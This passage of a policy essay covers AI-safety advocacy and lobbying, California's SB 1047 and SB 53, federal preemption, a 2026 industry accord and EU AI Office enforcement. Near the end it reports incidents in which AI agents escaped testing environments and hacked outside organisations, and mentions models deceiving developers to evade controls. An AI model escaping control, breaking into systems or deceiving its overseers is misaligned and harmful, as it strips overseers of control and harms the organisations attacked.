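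US tax law treats these methods differently. An ordinary charity, known as a 501(c)(3) after the relevant section of the tax code, may not make lobbying a substantial part of its work. Most can choose a more exact rule, under which they may spend on lobbying up to:

- 20 per cent of the first $500,000 of their yearly spending on charitable work
- 15 per cent of the next $500,000
- 10 per cent of the next $500,000
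- 5 per cent of the rest, up to a total of $1 million

A charity that spends $2 million a year can therefore spend up to $250,000 on lobbying, of which at most a quarter, $62,500, can go toward urging the public to contact legislators. Under this rule, only messages that take a view on specific legislation count as lobbying. The charity's staff could tell senators all year that AI is dangerous without using any of the allowance, but they would start to use it once they asked senators to vote a certain way on a particular bill.

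The Center for AI Policy was a 501(c)(4), a type of nonprofit that can lobby without limit. Its donors couldn't deduct their gifts from their taxes, and many foundations can't easily fund such groups. Tax law therefore makes it cheaper for donors to fund research and general education than lobbying.

| Method | What it can change | What it costs | Limits on US charities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct briefings | One politician's or staffer's knowledge, and sometimes a public commitment | A few thousand dollars or pounds per meeting or signature, on the rough estimates above | None for general education; asking for support on a bill counts as lobbying |
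| Expert statements | How respectable a concern looks | Mainly the organisers' time | Few, unless the statement backs a particular bill |
| Public campaigns | How many voters a politician hears from | Little per email, but a large staff for a mass campaign | Urging people to write about a bill uses the smaller allowance |
| Electoral spending | Who holds a seat, and what other candidates fear | Often millions of dollars in one race | Charities may not support or oppose candidates |

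### What money buys

Campaign donations help people get meetings with senior people in congressional offices. In *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016), Kalla and Broockman describe an experiment in which a political organisation asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its members. All the members who would attend had donated to campaigns, but the organisation told only a randomly chosen share of the offices about the donations. Senior people made themselves available three to four times as often when they knew they would be meeting donors. Most requests still didn't lead to a meeting with a senior person, and the experiment didn't test whether the meetings changed any votes.

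In Brussels, industry gets most of the meetings. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group cited in the CeSIA essay, counted 97 meetings on AI between senior European Commission officials and outsiders in 2023. Industry had 84 of them, including ten for Google, while civil society had 12 and academics one. lgonza found a similar imbalance in London, with at least 530 ministerial meetings on AI with industry and about one with ControlAI from late 2024 to the end of 2025. Officials have to talk to the industries they regulate, so frequent meetings don't show that they believe what industry tells them.

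Money predicts lobbying success less well than access does. *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), by Frank Baumgartner and four colleagues, follows 98 randomly chosen Washington lobbying issues for four years each. On about six in ten, policy hadn't changed at all by the end, and the link between a side's resources and its success was weak. One reason is that existing policy already reflects earlier lobbying, so rich groups often spend their money defending what they have.

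AI companies have the easier job when they oppose a new safety law, because they only have to keep things as they are. They lose that advantage when they ask Congress to override state AI laws, because they then need a bill to pass. The Center for AI Policy's failure to get a law through in two years is weak evidence about its skill, since most campaigns fail to do so in four.

Election spending far exceeds the advocacy groups' budgets. Leading the Future, which opposes strict AI regulation, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. That would have funded the Center for AI Policy for 60 years. Leading the Future works through super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. On the other side, Anthropic gave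 $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. The totals for the November 2026 elections will not be available until the committees file their final reports.

Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act in the state legislature, ran for Congress and lost after the AI industry campaigned openly against him. A reader of the CeSIA essay said he lost by four points, against earlier expectations of 10 to 15, and took this as a sign that the attacks had backfired. A single result can't show that, because candidates beat expectations for many reasons. Other legislators may also remember the loss more clearly than the margin.

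### Whether to mention extinction

Advocates choose both how to describe the danger and what to ask for, though the debate often treats these as one choice. The Center for AI Policy spoke openly about catastrophic risk but asked for audits. Its staff tended to get blank stares and a short meeting when they raised a ban or a pause on superintelligence research, but were invited back when they raised audits.

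ControlAI is known for being blunter. It asks American lawmakers for a global prohibition and says it has briefed over 100 members of Congress and staff since mid-2025. ControlAI's *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* explains that in Britain, however, the group started with the statement about regulation and turned to a ban after parliamentarians knew the subject better. Its most successful campaign therefore combined a frank account of the risk with a moderate first request, much like the Center's approach.

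Advocates who prefer to start with nearer harms argue that people come to AI risk through things they already care about. The CeSIA essay cites a 2025 report by the research group Seismic that lends support to this view, with jobs and mental health as possible starting points. The essay concedes that if the report is right, much past advocacy may have achieved nothing. The American policy writer Dean Ball, who attended an international summit in Delhi, says that talk of AGI sounds impolite and rather American in global policy circles. An advocate who opens with it may therefore lose the audience.

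An official who never learns the real reason for a policy may drop it when it becomes inconvenient, or aim it at the wrong target. A minister who supports testing chatbots only to protect children has no reason to test a system that a company uses privately to do AI research. For a related reason, CeSIA refused to sign a joint submission to an international consultation. The text didn't name a single risk, not even cyberattacks, although most of the roughly ten organisations involved had publicly called for "red lines" on AI.

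Only one of the 1,534 submissions to the UN's Global Dialogue on AI governance contained the word "takeover", which the essay presents as part of a pattern of self-censorship. A reader then had an AI model check all the submissions for the idea rather than the word, and it found that 108 of them, or 7 per cent, raised loss of control. The writer looked again and judged that only about nine discussed it in existential terms. Even that low number is weak evidence of self-censorship, because many of the organisations may not believe in the risk.

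The blank stares the Center met with may also be out of date. At a House roundtable in April 2026, the Republican Eli Crane asked the panel whether the AI race might be "engineering our own destruction", according to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI*, from Rep. Min's office. An advocate who meets Crane now doesn't need to introduce existential risk by first talking about chatbots and homework.

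### Whether advocacy can backfire

Climate policy is the usual example of the risk of tying a cause to one party. Once American voters came to see it as a Democratic cause, many Republicans had a reason to oppose it regardless of the evidence. Lgonza's comparison includes a milder British example. The Conservative Environment Network spent 15 years building a caucus of more than 130 MPs, all from one party, and the 2024 election reduced it to 49.

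Concern about AGI in Congress seems to be bipartisan, although the CeSIA essay replies that AI policy is already partisan and advocates therefore have little left to lose. In the essay's own figures, an earlier version of the count of members who had discussed AGI or loss of control included 18 Republicans and 21 Democrats. *What Washington Says About AGI* found no partisan split either. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* quotes Jill Tokuda, a Democrat, calling superintelligence one of the largest existential threats, and Dusty Johnson, a Republican, saying that the same hearing had probably scared many of his colleagues. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) reports that both parties were floating proposals in September 2026 after a series of AI-related cyber incidents. Advocates could still lose this balance, and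 large election spending on either side seems a likely way to do so.

Richard Ngo, a researcher who has worked at OpenAI, worries that advocacy can backfire in a different way. If advocates raise the alarm without a concrete proposal, some listeners conclude that they should build the technology first, which is roughly how OpenAI began. The essay answers that advocates now have plenty of proposals. Those help with a legislator who is looking for something to do, but they won't move Crawford or Guthrie, who already have a policy of trying to win.

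Ball also fears that early laws will lock in the wrong approach. The essay argues in response that if the chance of an AI takeover is about one in two, delay is far more dangerous than a flawed law. Few legislators would accept that estimate, and the argument fails for anyone who puts the risk at one in a thousand. Having a law expire after five years unless Congress renews it would address some of Ball's concern at any estimate of the risk, but industry lobbyists could then end the law just by keeping Congress from acting.

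## Adoption: how a proposal becomes a decision, and what staff placed in government change

Most bills fail because the legislature never acts on them. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, counted 1,134 AI bills in American state legislatures in 2025. States enacted 131 of them, about 12 per cent, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

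Adoption usually takes several decisions in turn. In the United States, a legislator must introduce the bill, committees must approve it, both houses must pass the same text, and a governor or president must sign it. Anyone who controls one of these steps can refuse, or agree only in return for changes.

### Where a bill can stop

A bill first needs a legislator to introduce it. In California, outside groups can also formally sponsor a bill, which usually means they helped write it and will lobby for it. The official analysis of *SB 53* (California Legislature, 2025), an AI safety law the state adopted that year, names Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project as sponsors.

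A broad bill must then get through several committees. In June 2026 two members of the US House, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, released a 269-page draft on AI that ranged from safety rules to teacher training. As one bill it would have gone to as many as eight committees, so they split it up, as Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. Eleven bills carrying most of the package cleared the House Science Committee in July, but by mid-September none had reached a vote of the full House. The safety rules went to a different committee, which had not yet held a hearing. Splitting a package helps the popular parts advance, but the contested part loses the votes that the popular parts would have brought.

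A committee that controls spending can hold a bill back even if everyone else supports it. California's appropriations committees put costly bills on a "suspense file" and decide on hundreds of them in one sitting, without further testimony. LegiScan's *CA SB1047* (2024) records that the Senate's committee put an earlier AI safety bill there by seven votes to none. That bill later left the file, but others die there without any legislator having to oppose them on the floor.

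If the second house amends a bill, the first has to vote again. The governor can then veto it. California's legislature can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each house, but it has not done so for more than 40 years.

### SB 1047

SB 1047, the bill on the suspense file, reached the governor. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced it in February 2024. A California State Senate press release lists the Center for AI Safety Action Fund among its co-sponsors, so part of the existential-risk field supported it from early on. *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis for a hearing that April, describes a bill that would require safeguards from developers of powerful AI models, impose duties on companies that rent out computing power, and create a state body to oversee the models.

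LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists five amended versions between June and late August. The August amendments, which followed criticism from Anthropic and other companies, narrowed the bill most. Wiener dropped a proposed enforcement division and perjury charges for false statements to the state. Developers would have to take "reasonable care" to prevent catastrophic harm, instead of providing "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe. The Attorney General could seek the largest penalties only after a violation had caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

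The Assembly passed the result by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, according to the encyclopedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Overriding a veto would have taken 54 votes in the Assembly and 27 in the Senate, so supporters had enough votes only in the Senate.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected that it selected models by their cost and the computation used to develop them, although smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it didn't consider whether a system was used for critical decisions or with sensitive data. He thought such a law could give the public "a false sense of security". But he agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, and he accepted that California might have to act alone if Congress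 didn't. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reported that on the same day he had enlisted experts to help the state.

### What SB 53 kept and what it gave up

Those experts, led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment, published their final report in June 2025. They favoured more openness from developers, whistleblower protections, reporting of serious incidents and outside evaluation. Wiener expanded SB 53 to include much of this. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) says the final law adopted key elements of the report. The Senate gave final approval by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), and Newsom signed the bill exactly one year after his veto.

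The two bills have the same author and compute threshold, but their requirements for companies are very different. The table compares the text the legislature sent to Newsom in 2024, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), with the signed law as it appears in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025).

| Duty | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | A written protocol before training starts, good enough to meet a duty of reasonable care | A published framework that describes the company's own approach, which it must then follow |
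| Shutdown | The ability to promptly stop training and every copy the developer controls | None |
| Release | Forbidden if there is an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Allowed, with a public summary of the risk assessments |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | None, but the framework must describe how the company uses outside assessors |
| Incident reports | To the Attorney General within 72 hours | To the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
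| Use inside the company | Same ban as for release, except for training, evaluation and legal compliance | Summaries of risk assessments to the state, normally every three months |
| Companies that rent out computing power | Identify large customers, keep records and be able to shut them down | None |
| Whistleblowers | Protection for all employees, including contractors and unpaid advisers on critical harms | Protection mainly for employees who work on safety-incident risks |
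| Oversight body | A nine-member Board of Frontier Models | None; an existing department recommends updates to definitions |
| Largest civil penalty | 10 per cent of the cost of the training computation, then 30 per cent for later violations | $1 million per violation |

The biggest loss was a standard of care that developers didn't set themselves. Under SB 1047, a court could have decided that a developer had taken too little care, whatever the developer's own plan said. SB 53 instead requires a large developer to write its own framework and comply with it, so a company can choose to commit to very little. It can also weaken the framework later if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

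Suppose a company's tests show that a new model could help an amateur make a dangerous virus, and the company's framework allows release as long as staff monitor what users ask. SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General argue in court that the remaining risk was unreasonable. SB 53 lets the company release the model but requires it to publish a summary of the assessment, with any redactions the law permits.

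SB 53 changed which incidents companies must report, as well as lengthening the deadline. SB 1047 counted the theft or escape of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) as an incident if it increased the risk of critical harm. SB 53 counts unauthorised access to the weights only if it results in death or injury, so a company that discovers a theft may have no duty to report it to California until someone is hurt. But SB 53 does require a report if a model deceives its developer to get round controls in a way that clearly raises catastrophic risk, even if nobody has been hurt.

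Maximum penalties also fell. For a model whose computation cost $500 million, SB 1047 would have allowed penalties of up to $50 million for a first violation and $150 million for a later one. But those penalties required harm or an imminent threat, while SB 53 allows up to $1 million when a large developer fails to publish a required document. SB 53's smaller penalty might change routine behaviour more because it can apply earlier. SB 53 is also stronger on models that companies use only internally, because the state gets regular reports about them.

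The audit requirement was the last to be removed. The successive drafts in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) show that an earlier version of the bill would have required audits every year from 2030. The experts had spoken well of outside evaluation in their report, so this concession can't have come from the research alone.

Newsom's veto message was also a poor guide to what he would sign. His main complaint was about the threshold, yet SB 53 still selects models by computation, regardless of how people use them. It differs from the vetoed bill in what it demands of companies. A drafter who took the message literally would have replaced the threshold and kept the audits, and Newsom might have vetoed the bill again. The expert report probably helped by giving him grounds to call the new bill evidence-based, which is close to what Carol Weiss called the political use of research.

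### How the duties spread

Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states when he signed it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York's legislature had already passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, in a stricter form. That version would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul used her signature to narrow the bill, signing it that December after its sponsors agreed to amendments that brought it close to SB 53. The amendments removed the ban on release and cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million, but kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

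Illinois has also produced a frontier safety law, SB 315. Lawyers cited in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) point out that the federal draft of June 2026 appears to draw on the laws of all three states.

A bill similar to California's law failed in Utah. HB 286, written by the Republican legislator Doug Fiefia, had the same compute threshold, revenue limit and 15-day deadline for incident reports. It cleared a House committee without dissent. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", and the bill died in the Senate (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). In June Fiefia beat a sitting senator in a primary by 69.5 per cent to 30.5. He plans to reintroduce the bill, so it may only have been delayed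 by a year.

### Whether Congress will override the states

Congress could override, or pre-empt, all these state laws at once, and the technology industry has repeatedly asked it to pre-empt at least some of them. CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, argues that companies can't easily follow 50 sets of definitions, and that small firms suffer most. CCIA estimates that pre-emption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, mostly because faster growth would raise tax revenue, but that figure depends on CCIA's own assumptions about how quickly firms would adopt AI.

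Opponents have so far blocked the main attempts to pre-empt state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. An attempt to put pre-emption into the annual defence bill failed later that year, as Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) notes. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and withheld some broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws.

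In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a single national standard for AI. Its framework opposed a new federal body to regulate AI but would let states enforce general laws that protect children and consumers (Lennett, 2026, *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation*). In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement saying that some state laws already conflict with federal rules and are therefore pre-empted. The privacy group EPIC replied that the commission has no power to pre-empt state laws. None of these measures is a statute, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes.

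Obernolte and Trahan's draft would have blocked states for three years from regulating how companies develop AI models. In return, large developers would have faced licensed independent auditors every six months and penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The draft proposed a stronger form of the audits lost in California. Several House Democrats and consumer groups rejected it because it would have pre-empted state law.

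The safety part became the FRONTIER Act in July. It would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In November the Democrats won both houses of Congress, and Trahan began to rewrite the bill so that it would override only weaker state laws (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). If the federal deadline for incident reports were ten days, for example, Trahan's version would keep New York's 72-hour rule and override California's 15-day rule. Obernolte had not agreed to the change by the end of the month.

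The National Governors Association also wants the federal government to handle national and international risks and leave states room to govern how people use AI, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*. That division could fit a federal law on catastrophic risk quite well. But Schruers, Fiefia and EPIC's director, who are on opposite sides of the preemption debate, all doubted on 1 December that Congress would pass a comprehensive law within a year (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

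### An agreement without a vote

The White House adopted an agreement much faster by avoiding Congress. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord creates no new legal requirements and that Trump called it "morally binding".

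The companies agreed to four layers of control:

1. They monitor their models during training and use, particularly for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and make sure that the models do not break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them as well.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that somebody fixes any problems.

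On paper, the accord goes further than California's SB 53, which has no equivalent of the third layer. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains that the accord sets no common testing method and no government-appointed auditor. A company can choose a lenient auditor, and the four commitments don't include publishing what the auditor finds. Companies can face a civil penalty for ignoring their SB 53 frameworks, but the consequences of ignoring the accord are embarrassment and perhaps the president's anger.

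The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord adds that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Legislators could cite that line to argue for a law, since companies that have publicly promised audits will find it harder to call them impossible. The accord could also weaken the case for a law if legislators decide that the problem is already under control. ABP Live's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence' AI Accord* reports that Trump told reporters he was seeing "tremendous self-policing".

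### Whether officials act on evidence

None of these decisions followed an experiment showing that one safety rule works better than another. Some city governments do have experiments comparing one option with another, and researchers have checked whether officials use the results. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) followed up 73 randomised trials that 30 American cities ran with a team of behavioural scientists between 2015 and 2019. A typical trial compared two versions of a letter, such as one asking people to pay overdue traffic fines. From March 2021, the researchers asked each city department whether it still used the new version.

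Cities had adopted 20 of the 73 changes, or 27 per cent. They adopted 30 per cent of the changes that showed a clear benefit in a trial and 25 per cent of the rest. Adoption depended most on whether the city had already been sending a similar letter before the trial. Cities adopted 67 per cent of changes (14 of 21) when they had, compared with 12 per cent (6 of 52) when the letter was new. The gap was just as large within the same city, and it also appeared for emails, which cost almost nothing to send.

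DellaVigna and colleagues attribute most of this to inertia. A department that sends a letter every month already has staff and a routine for it, so changing the words is easy, but somebody has to decide to send a new letter again after the researchers leave. They estimate that adopting every effective change would have improved the targeted outcomes by an average of 2.7 percentage points, three times what the cities achieved.

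The trials are too few to establish that evidence hardly matters. The difference between 30 and 25 per cent has a margin of error of about 20 points either way, so strong evidence could still have a substantial effect. Cities also adopted 38 per cent of the changes with the largest effects and 17 per cent of those with the smallest, although that difference could be due to chance too.

These results are hard to apply to existential risk. Nobody lobbies against a clearer parking notice, and the cities had settled any political objections before each trial began. An AI law has rich opponents, and legislators have no trial to consult, because catastrophes can't be studied in randomised trials. Inertia might matter less than opposition for such laws. Still, SB 53 is a little like the letters that cities were already sending, because it turned an existing practice into a duty. According to its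 preamble, the major AI developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily. SB 1047 would have required much more that was new.

The same study's comparison table includes cases closer to national policy. Chinese ministries expanded nationwide 54 per cent of 633 regional policy experiments, including carbon trading and farm insurance. Those ministries didn't need a legislature's votes the way American reformers do.

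In an experiment in Brazil, the economist Jonas Hjort and his co-authors told randomly selected mayors about research showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes on time. A year or more later, the informed mayors' municipalities were 10 percentage points more likely to use such letters. Because the mayors were chosen at random, this is better evidence of cause and effect than the American comparison. In a separate experiment, officials were willing to pay for the results of policy evaluations, changed their beliefs when they saw them, and valued larger studies more.

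But a reminder letter is close to an ideal case. It costs little, brings money into the mayor's own budget within months, and can be sent without anyone else's permission. A policy against engineered pandemics costs money now, and if it works, voters don't see the benefit. DellaVigna and colleagues reanalysed the Brazilian data and estimated that the information had more effect in municipalities that already sent taxpayers some kind of communication, though they note that another explanation would also fit.

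### Placing experts in government

In the American study, city staff and other local policymakers also said that priority from decision-makers would help them adopt successful changes more than money, logistical help or staff training would, and they put stronger evidence near the bottom. Cities adopted changes more often when the employee who had worked on the trial was still there (33 per cent, against 19 per cent when that employee had left). That difference could be due to chance, but it fits the idea that a proposal needs someone inside the city government who remembers it.

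Fellowship programmes place such people in government and fund them. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) has sent roughly 4,000 scientists to Washington since 1973. TechCongress has placed more than 100 technologists in Congress since 2016. The Horizon Institute for Public Service began placing fellows in the early 2020s. It concentrates on emerging technologies such as AI and biotechnology, and is the closest of the three to the existential-risk field. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, was Horizon's main early funder.

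A fellow usually works under a legislator or official for about a year. She might explain what a compute threshold measures, suggest witnesses for a hearing, or notice that a definition in a draft exempts the models it was meant to cover. An outside group that wanted to correct the same definition would first have to learn that the draft existed. She can also prepare a memo in case a member of Congress becomes interested in the subject, though she can't make the member care about it.

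The programmes mostly publish where their fellows worked and what they did next. As with the research fellowships, there is no comparison group, and offices that ask for an AI expert are already interested in AI. A programme could learn more by recording which offices wanted a fellow but didn't get one, then comparing their bills and hearings with those of similar offices that did. Crowley and colleagues' trial, which randomly assigned congressional offices to have contact with researchers, shows that experiments in Congress are possible.

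The main criticism is about who funds the staff. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding, through Horizon, the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Critics argued that a few rich donors were steering officials towards speculative catastrophes and away from present harms such as discrimination. They also worried that rules such as licences for advanced AI would favour the leading companies, some of which had ties to Open Philanthropy. Two months later Politico reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and other companies were helping to pay for AI fellows that AAAS had placed in the Senate, so the objection applies at least as strongly to industry money.

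Horizon replied that it does not promote particular policies or select fellows for their views on AI risk, and that its funders don't decide which fellows go to which offices. The offices choose and supervise the fellows. Defenders of such programmes add that Congress lacks its own experts, having closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, and that without fellows its staff would depend even more on lobbyists.

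This answers the charge that donors give fellows orders, but it doesn't fully answer the milder charge that donors influence which kinds of expert offices can get for free. An office with no money for a specialist will take a free one, so if one funder pays for most of the free specialists in a subject, the office will hear more about that funder's concerns even if every fellow is fair. Publishing each fellow's funding and drawing on donors who disagree with each other would reduce the problem. Congress could remove most of it by paying for the posts itself.

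### Training officials

Training is meant to improve the judgement of people who already have authority. Unlike a fellowship, it does not raise the question of who pays the participant's salary, though the choice of teachers and material can still favour one side. In 2022 Congress ordered an AI training programme for federal employees who buy and manage technology, which reaches far more people than any fellowship could.

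The Pakistani trial by Mehmood, Naseer and Chen, which DellaVigna and colleagues include in their comparison table, tested a course about AI with 301 deputy ministers, an unusually senior group. It measured their support for using AI in policy, which is an attitude to a mostly hypothetical choice. It is also the wrong attitude to measure for a course on existential risk, which would need to make officials better at telling a dangerous use of AI from a harmless one. Such a course could fail at that even if everyone left more enthusiastic about the technology. A better test would give trained and untrained officials the same flawed draft law and count how many of its loopholes each group found.

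## Implementation: government capacity to carry out and enforce a policy

The EU's duties for developers of general-purpose AI models began in August 2025, but for a year nobody could fine a developer who ignored them. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees these models, gained that power on 2 August 2026. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, calls the office's approach before that date "very cooperative" in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

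Government capacity is the staff, expertise, money, legal powers and information that the responsible body needs to carry out and enforce a policy. A grace period before enforcement makes sense for a complicated law, but if the body never gets this capacity, the policy can remain unenforced permanently.

### What has to follow the signature

| Task | What it takes | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
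| Guidance | Lawyers and engineers who can explain what a broad duty means in practice | Each company chooses the reading that costs it least |
| Technical standards | Agreed tests, and independent experts with time to sit on committees | Inspectors can't tell a pass from a fail, or legislators postpone the duty |
| Hiring | Competitive pay, quick recruitment and a steady budget | The other tasks wait, or the companies do them |
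| Information-gathering | A right to demand documents, people who can understand them, and a safe channel for whistleblowers | The regulator knows only what companies volunteer |
| Inspection | Access to the models and secure computers to test them on | Nobody checks what the documents claim |
| Penalties | A power to fine, evidence that would survive in court, and political backing | Companies can treat the law as optional |
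| Review | Records of incidents, and a date by which somebody must report on the law | An outdated threshold stays in force |

Missing standards have already delayed part of the AI Act. The standards bodies fell behind schedule in writing standards for high-risk AI systems, a category that includes software for screening job applicants. An amending law then postponed the rules for most such systems to December 2027, and for those built into regulated products to August 2028, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

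A large fine can't make up for weak inspection. Suppose a developer with a turnover of €20 billion can save €50 million by skipping some safety tests. The EU's maximum fine of 3 per cent of turnover would be €600 million. Skipping the tests is profitable unless the chance of receiving the full fine is at least one in twelve. If the regulator has too few people to read the developer's documents, that chance might be one in fifty, which makes the expected fine €12 million. Hiring enough people to improve detection takes years, whereas legislators can raise the maximum fine with a single amendment.

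### The AI Office's first four months

The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce large-scale risks, but it doesn't list the tests they should run. Much of the detail is in a voluntary code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. A developer can sign the code or find another way to meet the same duties. Meta refused to sign when the code came out, so it had to find its own way to show that it met them.

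The AI Office gets much of its scientific expertise from outside. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* reports that Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, is the office's lead scientific adviser and that a panel of 60 independent experts supports its enforcement work. The panel's chair is Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former executive director of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, so some of the field's own researchers now take part in implementation. But a panel that meets occasionally can't do the daily work of reading safety documents. In the 2025 count of the field, the AI Office and its British and American counterparts had only 85 people combined.

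The AI Office has strong powers on paper. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a developer to reduce a risk, and impose fines. *EU-Kommission* (etailment, 2026) reports that in extreme cases the Commission can restrict a model, withdraw it from the market or recall it, and that the Commission is building its own secure environments for testing models. Until those are ready, the Office cannot fully use its power to evaluate, because testing a dangerous model requires a secure environment.

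The office sent its first formal requests for information within four weeks of gaining its powers. Mätzler gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. In one set of requests, the office asked developers of advanced models about security, outside evaluation, and how they monitor models after release. It sent the other set to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data or taken part in informal talks with the office. In each request, the office must warn that false or incomplete answers can lead to fines. It headed the letters "Simple request for information", which is confusing because a company may ignore a "simple" request under the Act's separate rules for AI systems. Mondaq describes the requests to model developers as legally binding.

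The AI Office faced its first hard case after two incidents in the summer of 2026. An OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model broke into three outside organisations during tests. Both companies voluntarily gave the office documents. The office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews account cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

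The Commission may not have the legal power to act on the answers. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) questions whether the Act covers models that escape during testing, because it exempts research. Some lawyers think the exemption includes testing. In Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, people familiar with the case say the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, which is likely to be the Commission's reply. If the lawyers are right, more staff won't help, and the EU would have to return to policy design to rewrite the exemption. *Beyond Training* had already warned about how the Act treats models that companies use only internally.

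In November the Commission sent follow-up questions asking how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings soon, although the decision could slip to January 2027. A spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

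No fine had followed by early December 2026, but four months is too short to call that a failure. In July the Commission fined Google a total of €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, more than two years after the Act's main duties began to apply in March 2024. This also suggests that the Commission is willing to fine large American firms, although President Trump accuses it of using its technology laws to target them. A better early test than fines is whether the AI Office evaluates a model itself when a company's answers are inadequate.

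### Two expert bodies without powers

Britain and the United States have both set up teams of specialists to test advanced AI models: the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). They do similar work on very different budgets, and neither can give companies orders. By November 2026 the Trump administration had renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but most of the available evidence concerns its work under the earlier name.

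| | UK AISI | US CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | About £66 million a year, plus £120 million announced in October 2026 | $10 million a year, plus about $5 million in 2026 from a government loan |
| Staff | More than three times as many as CAISI | A small team, with Paul Christiano, formerly of OpenAI, as head of AI safety |
| Legal powers over companies | None | None |
| Access to unreleased models | Voluntary | Voluntary; Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI have worked with it |
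| Recent leadership | An interim director from the intelligence agency GCHQ | Two directors gone since April 2026, and an acting one |

The figure for AISI's annual budget comes from Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion piece that calls AISI the best-funded agency of its kind. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) puts AISI's budget at about eight times CAISI's, while Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts it at almost six times. The two estimates are consistent because Transformer includes this year's half of CAISI's $10 million loan in CAISI's funding.

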